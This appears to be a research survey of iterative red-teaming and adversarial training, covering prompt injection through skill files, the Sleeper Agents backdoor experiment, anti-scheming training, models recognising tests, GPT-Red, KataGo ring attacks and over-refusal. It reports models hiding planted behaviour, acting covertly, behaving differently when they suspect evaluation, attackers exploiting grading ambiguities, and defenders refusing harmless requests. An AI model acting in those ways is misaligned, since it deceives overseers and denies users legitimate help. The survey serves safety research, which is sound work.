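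The same two models did much worse in a coding test where the attacker hid instructions in a skill file, a document that tells a coding agent how to do a certain kind of work. The best handwritten method succeeded in all 40 attempts on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. The other two methods tested on Sonnet 4.6 failed in all 80 attempts.

Saban concludes that the models' resistance is specific to browsers, the setting that researchers have attacked most. The results fit that conclusion, but a coding agent is supposed to follow a skill file, whereas a browser agent has little reason to obey a web page. A model could therefore have learned to ignore orders from untrusted text and might still trust a skill file. The results show that a low ASR in one setting doesn't guarantee a low ASR in another, but they don't prove that the models rely on superficial cues in the browser.

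### Adversarial training that hides a behaviour

A model can also learn when to behave well. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) planted a hidden behaviour in language models and then tried to remove it with several kinds of safety training. For the adversarial-training experiment, they used models that answered ordinary prompts helpfully but wrote a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a marker indicating deployment.

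The attacker, another language model, did not have access to the marker. It searched for other prompts that would produce the hostile phrase and found some, because the planted behaviour could also occur without the marker. After the researchers trained the models to answer those prompts normally, the hostile phrase almost disappeared from responses to the attacker's prompts, but it still appeared nearly every time the marker was present.

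Training had made the models better at telling when to show the behaviour. Before training, they occasionally gave hostile answers to ordinary prompts, which would have warned a developer that something was wrong. Training removed that warning, and the loop's score would have shown almost complete success. A different attacker would have been no better at finding the behaviour unless it happened to use the marker.

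The experiment shows that adversarial training can conceal a behaviour, but not how often this happens to faults that nobody planted. The researchers trained the models to behave in two sharply different ways depending on one clear signal. A fault that arises by accident may have no such signal. It might be spread over many situations, in which case correcting it in some could weaken it in the others.

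### Models that suspect a test

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to act covertly, for example by withholding or distorting information a user would need. The models learned to reason about written rules against such conduct before acting. In 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

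But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions less common, so the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. The fall is so large that awareness may explain only part of it, but the 0.4% rate was measured in tests and could be higher in real use.

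This partly answers the objection to *Sleeper Agents*, since nobody had planted the covert behaviour in the main experiment. But it doesn't show that training against the behaviour taught the models to hide it, because models may come to suspect tests for other reasons. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that during training aimed only at greater ability, o3 began to reason about how it was being tested. It also cites Anthropic's report that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

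*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one frontier model voiced this suspicion so often in 2026 that an outside evaluator declined to judge its alignment. *EvalDetectBench* measures a related ability by asking models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the 12 models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark doesn't measure how often models suspect a test without being asked.

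A model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that, for all six models examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the model's internal activity. On its own, this is weak evidence of awareness, because the prompts may also differ in topic or style, and the internal activity would reflect that too. Stronger evidence comes from experiments, also cited in *EvalDetectBench*, in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with test awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

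## Does it help to retrain the attacker in every round?

A defender that has learned to resist one attacker may fail as soon as the attacker's methods change. Many developers therefore retrain the attacker too, so that each new defender faces an attacker trained against the previous defender. The loop is then a game between two learners, and learners in such games don't always improve.

### Rock, paper, scissors

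In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Retraining one player to beat the other's latest version is called a best response, and two players who take turns doing this can keep cycling through the same strategies.

Suppose the defender starts with rock. The attacker learns to play paper, so the defender retrains to play scissors. The attacker then switches to rock, the defender to paper, and the attacker to scissors. After three rounds, the defender is back to rock and the cycle repeats. Each retrained player wins every game against its latest opponent, so a developer who measured only that would see a series of successes and miss the cycle.

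The outcome changes if each player responds to the average of everything the other has played so far, a procedure called fictitious play. The defender's first three choices are still rock, scissors and paper, but the attacker now faces an even mixture of the three, against which every choice wins as often as it loses. In every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

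The guarantee applies to the average of the choices across rounds, not to the latest choice, which some other choice always beats. Similarly, AdaBoost's guarantee applies to the combined vote of its classifiers, not to the last classifier alone. A developer could keep every version of a model and pick one at random for each request, but an attacker who can try repeatedly would eventually reach a version that fails.

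A language model can learn to resist several attacks at once, unlike a rock-paper-scissors player, who must choose one move. For example, an assistant that ignores instructions in emails can also ignore them on web pages. Retraining the attacker and defender in turn should therefore bring back old strategies mainly when one of the models forgets what it learned earlier. To prevent this, developers keep old attacks in the defender's training data and train the attacker against several defenders.

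Over-blocking can cause the attacker and defender to start cycling again. If the attacker also wins when the model refuses a harmless request, a defender that becomes more cautious after one round is easier to beat with harmless requests in the next.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a defender at equilibrium would answer every prompt safely. In the paper's game, a reward model scores each answer between −1 and 1, with harmful answers below zero and plain refusals at zero. Training rewards the defender for high scores and the attacker for low ones.

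The result follows in two steps:

- The defender can always refuse everything and score zero. At equilibrium it can't gain by switching, so it must already be scoring at least zero.
- The attacker can't gain by switching either. If some prompt led to a score below zero, the attacker would switch to it, so no such prompt exists.

"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, which may be wrong. The score is also an average over the answers the defender might give, so a mixture of helpful and harmful answers could still reach zero. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues accept is difficult in practice.

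### Training both sides

Methods that alternate between an attacker and a defender date back to at least 2023, when MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming) appeared. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI list MART among earlier methods that used prompted attackers or trained attackers on narrow goals in few settings.

Liu and colleagues used self-play, in which one model was both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrote harmful requests to disguise them and harmless ones to make them look suspicious. As defender, it responded to the rewritten requests, and lost if it helped with a harmful one or refused a harmless one. When they instead trained only the attacker, against an unchanging defender, it used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

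The defender also did better on some tests. The original Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 74.2% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak. Training on a fixed set of attacks lowered this to 50.5%, and self-play lowered it to 37.2%. But on DAN, a collection of older jailbreaks, the two trained models were almost equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%. X-Teaming, the adaptive multi-turn attack, still succeeded 66% of the time after self-play, down from 76%.

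In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a separate defender, Qwen2.5-7B, switching between them every ten updates. The table shows the share of test prompts that drew harmful answers.

| Test | Before training | Trained against a 7B attacker | Trained against a 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
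| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |

The larger attacker produced a safer defender on all three tests, though only slightly safer on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the gain on DAN was small because their attacker had settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Two techniques for making its word choices less predictable did not solve the problem, which fits PIPETTE's evidence that variety in strategy matters more than variety in wording.

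A retrained attacker also helps little if it is too weak to challenge the defender. When Bullwinkel and colleagues did not train the attacker beforehand, the defender dominated, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. Over three runs, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the defender 32.1% of the time on average without this earlier training and 21.8% with it, although the runs varied widely.

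### A growing list of strategies

Updating the attacker's instructions instead of its weights takes less compute. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du et al., 2026) tested this on a guard, a model that checks each action an agent proposes against a written policy. A policy might forbid transfers above $500 while allowing smaller ones. In every test violation, the agent used a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so the guard couldn't succeed just by memorising a list of banned tools.

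The guard was Qwen3-14B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the attacker and Claude Sonnet 5 the agent, and neither changed during the experiment. In each of ten rounds:

1. The attacker wrote requests, using strategies from a list. Some aimed at a violation and others were legitimate.
2. The agent, which hadn't seen the policy, proposed actions, and the guard judged them.
3. The researchers carried out the actions in a simulated environment, even those the guard would have blocked, to see what they did.
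4. They fine-tuned the guard on a balanced set of violations and permitted actions, including its own recent mistakes and saved examples from earlier rounds.

In one run, the list stayed at its original 18 strategies. In the other, the attacker proposed new strategies after seeing what had worked, and the researchers tested each one before adding it. Some had to get past the guard in cases where the old list had failed. Others were added for exploration and only had to not reduce the number of successes. The list grew to 25 by the eighth round and then stopped growing.

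ASR here is the share of violating test episodes in which at least one forbidden action went through. Over-blocking is the share of legitimate episodes in which the guard blocked anything. The in-domain scenarios came from groups represented in the training material, and the out-of-domain ones from other groups in the same simulated world.

| Guard | In-domain ASR | In-domain over-blocking | Out-of-domain ASR | Out-of-domain over-blocking |
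|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.63% | 3.55% | 17.11% | 1.97% |
| Ten rounds, fixed list | 10.84% | 6.73% | 9.21% | 5.92% |
| Ten rounds, growing list | 8.22% | 7.48% | 7.89% | 5.92% |

Repeated training with the old strategies achieved about three quarters of the in-domain reduction in misses. The growing list of strategies cut the remaining misses from 58 to 44 out of 535, but also raised wrongly blocked episodes from 36 to 40. Out of domain, the difference was only two misses in 152, and its 95% interval includes zero.

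Even the in-domain gain is smaller than it seems. The guard could flag an action for verification without blocking it, and the main score counted only outright blocks. The growing-list guard stopped 15 attacks that the fixed-list guard let through, but the fixed-list guard had flagged 13 of them. The new strategies had mostly made the guard block attacks it would otherwise have only flagged. When Shang and colleagues counted every flag as a block, the advantage disappeared. In-domain ASR was 2.80% with the fixed list and 2.99% with the growing one, and both guards blocked 12.52% of legitimate episodes.

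The comparison is based on one run of each kind. It also tested every guard on the same attacks, so it can't show how a guard from either run would perform against an attacker that adapts to it.

Shang and colleagues also compared two sources of labels. In the runs above, Claude Sonnet 5 decided whether each training example broke the policy. When a program that checked the coded rules labeled the examples instead, the guard missed more violations but blocked fewer legitimate actions. After ten rounds, its ASR was 11.40% in domain and 11.18% out of domain, and its over-blocking was 6.54% in domain and 2.63% out of domain.

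This result is surprising given the labels. Across 3,036 released examples where both the program and Claude gave a verdict, they disagreed on 191. In 180 of those, the program flagged a violation and Claude did not, so one might expect Claude's labels to produce a more lenient guard. However, each run generated its own training examples, so the difference may come from the examples rather than the labels.

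### Nine rounds of Go

Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but an earlier research team had trained an attacker that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games. The attacker is weak enough to lose to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat KataGo doesn't respond to until it is too late.

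Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove this weakness by retraining both the program and its attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained a new defender against the latest attacker, starting with the original one, and then trained a new attacker against that defender.

The defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to stay good at ordinary Go. Its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. The attacker could consult the defender's network while choosing its moves, but couldn't see the numbers inside it. The attacker's training stopped once it won most games at a set level of difficulty or used up its budget.

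How hard the defender is to beat depends on how far it searches ahead, measured in visits per move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. The table shows how D₉, the final defender, performed against different attackers.

| Attacker | Defender's search | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₉, trained against D₉ | 65,536 visits | 42% | 26% |
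| Separately trained attacker | 512 visits | 81% | under 5% |
| The same separate attacker | 4,096 visits | 4% | under 5% |

D₉ beat every earlier attacker, losing only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained on. But A₉ won 42% of games against D₉ even at 65,536 visits, and up to 90% when D₉ searched less.

Later defenders beat all the earlier attackers, and later attackers beat all the earlier defenders, so the two sides weren't cycling through the same strategies. But the defender kept losing to new variations of the same attack. Every attacker in the loop used some version of the ring, changing its size, its position or the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can easily teach a beginner to defend against all of them, but what the network learned from one version carried over poorly to the next.

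The loop also produced false signs of success. A₅, A₆ and A₈ did badly against the defenders they had trained to beat, and a developer who stopped after one of those rounds might have thought the weakness was gone. But A₉ then beat all of those defenders too. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three attackers did badly because they got stuck during training, not because the defenders were unusually robust. This also means that A₈, the latest attacker D₉ trained against, was a poor one.

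The separately trained attacker started from an early version of A₀ that had not yet discovered the ring attack. The researchers trained it against D₉, skipping the defenders in between, and it found yet another form of the attack.

KataGo's developer had been running a less formal loop. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games began from positions based on the known attack. The version from the end of 2023 never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new ring attacker that beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. They also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. That attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training games. Another ring attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

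To test whether the network's design was to blame, the researchers trained a Go program with a different design, a vision transformer. It lost 78% of games to a ring attacker at 65,536 visits. They suspect the cause is the usual training method, in which a program plays only against itself and so never faces an opponent that plays differently. They suggest maintaining a population of strategies during training, much as fictitious play does, and finding attacks with less compute, because the attacking half of their loop used 18 times as much compute as the defending half.

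### GPT-Red and its many defenders

Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red on a similar plan, with much more variety on both sides. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. Each training step went as follows:

1. The system picked a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data. It also chose the one place where the attacker could write, for example an email or a web page that the defender would read.
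2. GPT-Red drafted attacks, tried them on the defender and revised them. Only its final version counted.
3. Automated checks rejected attacks that broke the rules, and GPT-Red received no reward for them.
4. The defender met the final attack in the middle of its task and carried on from there.
5. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earned one for resisting and finishing its original task.

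The researchers made most of these tasks by adapting ones that OpenAI already used to train its models, including browsing, coding, and reading email. In some tasks, the attacker had to hide its instructions inside an image.

The checks in the third step matter because a trained attacker can earn rewards in ways no real attacker could. For example, it might change the format of the search tool's output, but a real attacker controls only the text of one page. In the jailbreak tasks, the checks also rejected prompts that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for a translation, since the model's answer would give the user nothing new.

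These checks can't catch every problem with the grading. In one task, the rules banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited such ambiguities.

They used many defenders to remedy the mode collapse of the preliminary runs. An attacker facing nine defenders has to learn each one's weaknesses, so attacks that beat one defender often failed on the other eight.

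They also tested this directly in a smaller experiment, with a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender. It trained against one of three attackers: a fixed model that wrote attacks from a prompt, the same fixed model able to try and revise its attacks, or an attacker that kept learning. The learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust final defender on direct prompt injections left out of training. Later versions of that attacker were also better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender, old or new. As in Go, there was little sign of the two models cycling back to earlier strategies.

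GPT-Red became a strong attacker. On scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender, it found far more working attacks than the human competitors had. InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-Red also tricked an AI agent running a real vending machine into cutting a price to $0.50. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider.

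OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results depend a good deal on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack classes, datasets and a whole domain (coding) left out of training | Stored attacks that had worked before | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| New exercise on the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, adapting to GPT-5.6 | ASR below 4%, averaged over attempts |
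| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | GPT-Red | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first row looks much worse than the second because of how the researchers chose the attacks. For one of the tests in the first row, they ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. The second row averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts. Its figure is a rate per attempt, so it understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

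GPT-Red supplied the attacks for most of these tests, including the only one in which an attacker adapted to GPT-5.6. The exceptions were the replayed human attacks from the competition and a benchmark of direct injections from Tensor Trust, an online game. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests, so stronger ones were needed. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house, so outsiders can't run it on other models.

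The effect of GPT-Red's attacks is also hard to separate from the other changes between models, and the Gemini study has the same problem. OpenAI had trained its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, and each new model was also more capable.

*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT consultancy ctsd, reports that the later OpenAI model of that name resists 99.99% of direct injections but fails in 8.5% of the scenarios tested with indirect ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fails in 4.8%. The 8.5% isn't evidence that OpenAI's models have become weaker since GPT-5.6, because it is a percentage of scenarios, while the earlier figure of under 4% is a percentage of attempts.

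### Why Go and GPT-Red point different ways

The Go and OpenAI defenders had similar results against the attackers they had trained against. D₉ lost only a few per cent of games to A₈, the last attacker it had faced in training. GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The Go researchers then went one step further than OpenAI and trained a new attacker, A₉, against the finished defender, which did worse against it.

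GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 but not against GPT-5.6, though it could try attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them. Similarly, A₈ hadn't trained against D₉ but could query D₉'s network during a game. The counterpart of A₉ would be a version of GPT-Red retrained against GPT-5.6, and its success rate could be well above 4%.

There are also reasons to expect OpenAI's loop to hold up better. The nine Go attackers all descended from one ancestor, each starting from its predecessor's weights, so the defender trained against a narrow range of attacks. GPT-Red trained against many defenders, with varied tasks and goals. The Go attackers also had generous access to the defender, with hundreds of days of GPU time to query it, while someone attacking a commercial chatbot sees only its replies and may lose the account after too many suspicious attempts.

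In other respects, Go should have been the easier case. The attacker can only make legal moves, and the defender is already superhuman and has no harmless requests to refuse by mistake. Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended applications. The ring attack has a simple solution, yet the network did not learn it in nine rounds of training. A model might likewise fail to learn the simple general defense against prompt injection, which is to ignore instructions from untrusted sources.

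A fresh attacker would help to show whether GPT-5.6 is robust or has overfitted to GPT-Red. The attacker would start from a model that had seen none of GPT-Red's attacks, perhaps one from another laboratory, and train against GPT-5.6 until it stopped improving. If it succeeded quickly, that would suggest overfitting. If it failed, either GPT-5.6 would be robust or the attacker would have got stuck, as three of the nine did in Go. Training the same attacker against a model from before the loop would help to tell these two cases apart, because an attacker that also fails against the old model is weak.

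The Go study comes close to this comparison. An early attacker trained against the original KataGo became A₀, which won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. When the same early attacker was trained against D₉ instead, it won only 4% at that search level. Nine rounds had therefore made the program much harder for a new attacker to beat at high search, although the new attacker still won 81% of games at 512 visits. But A₉, which had been trained throughout the loop, won 42% of games even when the defender used 16 times as many visits (65,536). A developer who tested D₉ only with the new attacker, and only at high search, would have missed the strongest attacker.

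## How fast do returns diminish, and what does each round cost?

In the nine-round Go experiment, searching for failures used 18 times as much compute as the training that corrected them. Search can easily use more compute than training in a mining loop, and it needs more after each successful round because fewer failures remain to be found.

### The arithmetic of search

Suppose a developer tests a model on random inputs and it fails on one in 1,000, so finding a failure takes 1,000 tries on average. If each round of training halves the failure rate, finding one takes 2,000 tries after the first round and about a million after the tenth. The table assumes that each round needs 200 failures to train on.

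| Round | Failure rate at the start | Tries needed to find 200 failures | Failures prevented per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 200,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 400,000 | 250 |
| 3 | 1 in 4,000 | 800,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 1 in 8,000 | 1,600,000 | 62.5 |

Each round costs twice as much as the last and prevents half as many failures, so the search cost per prevented failure quadruples with each round. Checking also gets more expensive because more of the apparent failures are false alarms.

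Jin and colleagues put the false-alarm rate of a typical modern detector at about one per 1,000 images, so a person would have to check about 1,000 images to find each hard negative. They considered this prohibitively expensive, so they mined video automatically. From 40 pedestrian videos of about half an hour each, their program collected 14,967 frames with at least one likely false alarm. Finding that many by hand would have meant examining some 15 million images. However, the automatic method produced noisier labels.

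The same method found fewer frames with hard negatives when it used a better detector. With SDS-RCNN, one of the strongest pedestrian detectors of the time, it found only 2,191. Retraining on them removed some false alarms, but the detector also missed more pedestrians. The frame counts for the two detectors aren't strictly comparable, because the detectors may assign confidence scores differently.

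An attacker that steers its search finds failures at a much higher rate than random sampling at first, but it too needs more effort per failure over time. Redwood's contractors, for instance, needed twice as many minutes per failure by the end, even with their rewriting tool.

### Sixty rounds for a small model, five for a large one

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how much compute the attacker and the defender each use in such a loop. They turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam or judging which of two chatbot answers is less harmful. Their main model family, Pythia, provided ten classifiers with the same design and pretraining data, ranging in size from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

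The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten word fragments to the end of a text. In each iteration, it uses the model's gradient to pick promising replacements for single fragments, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. The added text usually looks like gibberish. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of examples that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

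In each round, the researchers attacked 200 examples using the current model and added the results to a pool. They then trained on a mix of 1,000 attacked and clean examples. Attacked examples made up 200 of these in the first round and 800 from the fourth round on. Once the pool was large enough to choose from, they favoured recent attacks and those with the highest loss. This is close to weighting individual failures, which the path design doesn't do.

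On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. Further training brought it below 5% for models of every size. The improvement also held against a version of GCG with twice as many iterations as the strongest version used in training. The classifiers' accuracy on clean examples usually stayed the same or rose.

An attack of fixed strength hardly ever worked in the later rounds, so the researchers steadily raised the number of GCG iterations from 8 to 64 during training. Producing an attacked example could therefore take eight times as much compute at the end as at the beginning.

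Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to become equally robust. To use similar amounts of compute on each size, the researchers ran the largest models for five rounds and the smallest for 60. The compute needed to process a text is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a pass through the largest model takes about 1,500 times as much as a pass through the smallest, a difference too large to be offset by needing fewer examples.

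### Who gains when both sides double their compute?

Howe and colleagues then asked how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate, and how this changes as the defender trains for longer. If *D* is the compute spent on adversarial training and *A* is the compute the attacker needs, their trend lines have roughly the form

*A* = *k* × *D*ˢ,

where *k* is a constant and *s* is the slope of the line when both axes are logarithmic. Doubling *D* multiplies *A* by 2ˢ. With *s* = 1, the attacker would have to double its compute as well. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker could keep the same success rate by spending less than double.

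A slope of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, gives these figures:

| Defence compute | Attack compute needed for 2% success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 |

Doubling the defence budget raises the cost of an attack by about 41%. Making attacks ten times as expensive requires a budget a hundred times as large.

The slope compares only the growth rates of attack and defense compute, not the totals. The defender trains once and protects every copy of the model, while *A* is the compute needed to attack a single input. An attacker who wants to break a thousand different inputs with GCG needs roughly a thousand times as much, unless one successful text also works on other inputs.

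Howe and colleagues also argue that the defender could eventually gain the advantage. In their graph, the lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, which means that attacks need more compute for a given amount of defence compute. If models keep growing and the lines keep moving in that direction, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending, even with every slope below 1. Part of the effect arises because GCG has to run the target model at each iteration, and a larger target takes more compute to run. However, the trend comes from classifiers of at most 11.6 billion parameters, and extending it to a frontier chatbot is a long extrapolation. The researchers also note that larger models are more attractive targets.

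The balance was worse for the defender when the attack differed from those used in training, which all put gibberish at the end of the text. When the researchers moved the gibberish to a point 90% of the way through, the larger Pythia spam filters kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the start, no model was reliably protected, although they ran that test only once. The models had evidently learned something tied to position, much like the fine-tuned defences that refused harmless questions placed late in a prompt.

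Training on GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix one fragment at a time without using gradients. Training on random suffixes lowered GCG's success rate against small models only from above 95% to below 75%, and helped large models even less. A developer who saves money with a cheap search may therefore have to pay for the stronger one later.

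### How much does each round add?

Models that write answers instead of classifying text show similar early gains. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender (Llama-3.1-8B) against each other for three rounds and tested the defender on five kinds of jailbreak that it had not trained on. The StrongREJECT score they used is 0 for a refusal and rises to 1 as a harmful answer becomes more convincing and specific.

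| Defender | Average score | Fall in this round | Fall as a share of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.479 | | |
| After round 1 | 0.272 | 0.207 | 43% |
| After round 2 | 0.162 | 0.110 | 40% |
| After round 3 | 0.115 | 0.047 | 29% |

The absolute gains in the third column shrink quickly, but the second round still removed almost the same share of the remaining harm as the first (last column). Its absolute gain was smaller mostly because less harm was left to remove. Only the third round was clearly less effective.

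Results also vary widely around the average. PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal, still scored 0.278 on one of the two test sets after three rounds. On the same set, translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu became more effective after the first round, rising from 0.040 to 0.115, and two more rounds barely changed this. When Markasserithodi and colleagues scored the retrained attacker's own attacks, the result fell from 0.47 to 0.24 in the second round but only to 0.22 in the third.

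Other loops levelled off at around the same point. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) reports that most of the reduction in ASR came in the first two rounds and that ASR settled near the fourth. *EvoDefense* (2026) compared 1, 2, 5 and 10 rounds of a black-box defence, which works without access to the model's weights. The second round brought the largest gain for most models, and going beyond two to five rounds did not always help. In one case, ASR rose from 4.4% after two rounds to 6.6% after five.

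Training from human feedback, the standard way of teaching chatbots which answers people prefer, has a similar loop. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A chatbot trained for long enough learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call overoptimisation. Developers can then collect new comparisons of those answers and retrain the reward model, so the failures used in this loop are the reward model's mistakes.

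Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this loop for four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of the people. Quality improved with each round in the best set-ups, but gains shrank after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it requires more training in later rounds, because the fourth reward model trains on four batches of data. The total over four rounds is ten training batches instead of four, and over ten rounds it is 55 instead of ten.

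Wolf and colleagues also found that a round can be wasted if it starts from an overoptimised chatbot. When they continued from the latest version each round, a chatbot that had overoptimised early did not recover, even though its reward model kept getting new data. Restarting from the original version every time was the most reliable choice. The models were tiny by current standards (410 million parameters for the chatbot), so the number of useful rounds may be different for large ones.

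Returns did not decline steadily in a much larger loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model for Meta's chat apps. The team trained each version on fresh conversations and favoured prompts on which the current model scored badly. It compared eight versions with their predecessors in week-long randomised tests on real users. Seven did better, and the seventh of the eight produced the largest gain in how regularly people used the product, at 8.8%.

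With version V12, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The reward model scored V12 above the previous version 70.7% of the time on user conversations but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. The team attributed this to overfitting to the reward model and afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning. The loop measured engagement rather than reliability, and engagement has no obvious ceiling, whereas a failure rate can't fall below zero. The team also kept changing its data and training methods between versions, so the rounds were not really repetitions of the same procedure.

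### What the model loses along the way

A loop can keep lowering ASR while the model becomes less useful. After CHASE's first round, the defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation and reasoning, had dropped from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. It answered only 44.4% of the 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. It answered 96% of the questions about public figures' privacy but only 8% of the harmless requests set in games or fiction, the kind of framing its attacker used.

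Markasserithodi and colleagues also report that the defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests. But those requests came from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless examples in its training data, so this was the easier test to pass. They don't report XSTest results for the original model, which may already have refused some of those prompts. They also don't report usefulness scores for the second and third rounds, so readers can't compare each round's drop in harm scores with any loss of usefulness.

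Over-blocking need not grow much. The share of legitimate episodes that AgentPolicyForge's guard wrongly blocked rose from about 4% to about 7% over ten rounds, and Huang and colleagues report that their guardrail's false-alarm rate stayed very low through all four of its rounds. But the safety gain shrinks each round, so even a small fixed loss of usefulness per round will eventually outweigh it.

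### A newer version can be easier to break

Developers rarely change only one thing between releases, and protection gained in one version can disappear in the next. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, using two types of attack on each model. TAP, the tree search that Google also used on Gemini, adapts to the model's replies. PAP rewrites the request once, using a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated the answer harmful.

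| Model | TAP | PAP | Both | Attempts that got an answer | TAP, answered only | PAP, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% | 91.0% | 10.13% | 3.07% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% | 56.1% | 9.74% | 0.69% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% | 76.4% | 12.07% | 9.50% |

Fable 5.1 was three times as easy to break as Fable 5 when counted by attempts. The last three columns show that empty replies explain only part of this difference. Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among attempts that got an answer, TAP did almost as well against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, so much of Fable 5's advantage against this tree-search attack came from not answering. But with persuasion, Fable 5.1 did far worse than Fable 5 even on prompts that it answered.

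TAP's success rate on requests involving child safety fell from 18.6% for Opus 4.8 to 10.2% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Fable 5.1, but the models regressed seriously on persuasion. A developer who checked only one of these categories would have missed this difference.

The size of the regression is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success of both attack types, PAP and TAP, about equally, and should not have made the model safer on child safety. The second point is convincing, but the first is weaker because PAP relies on a single draft, while TAP can retry after a poor one, so a better writer could help PAP more. Rerunning the new attacker on Fable 5 would settle this, but nobody has done so.

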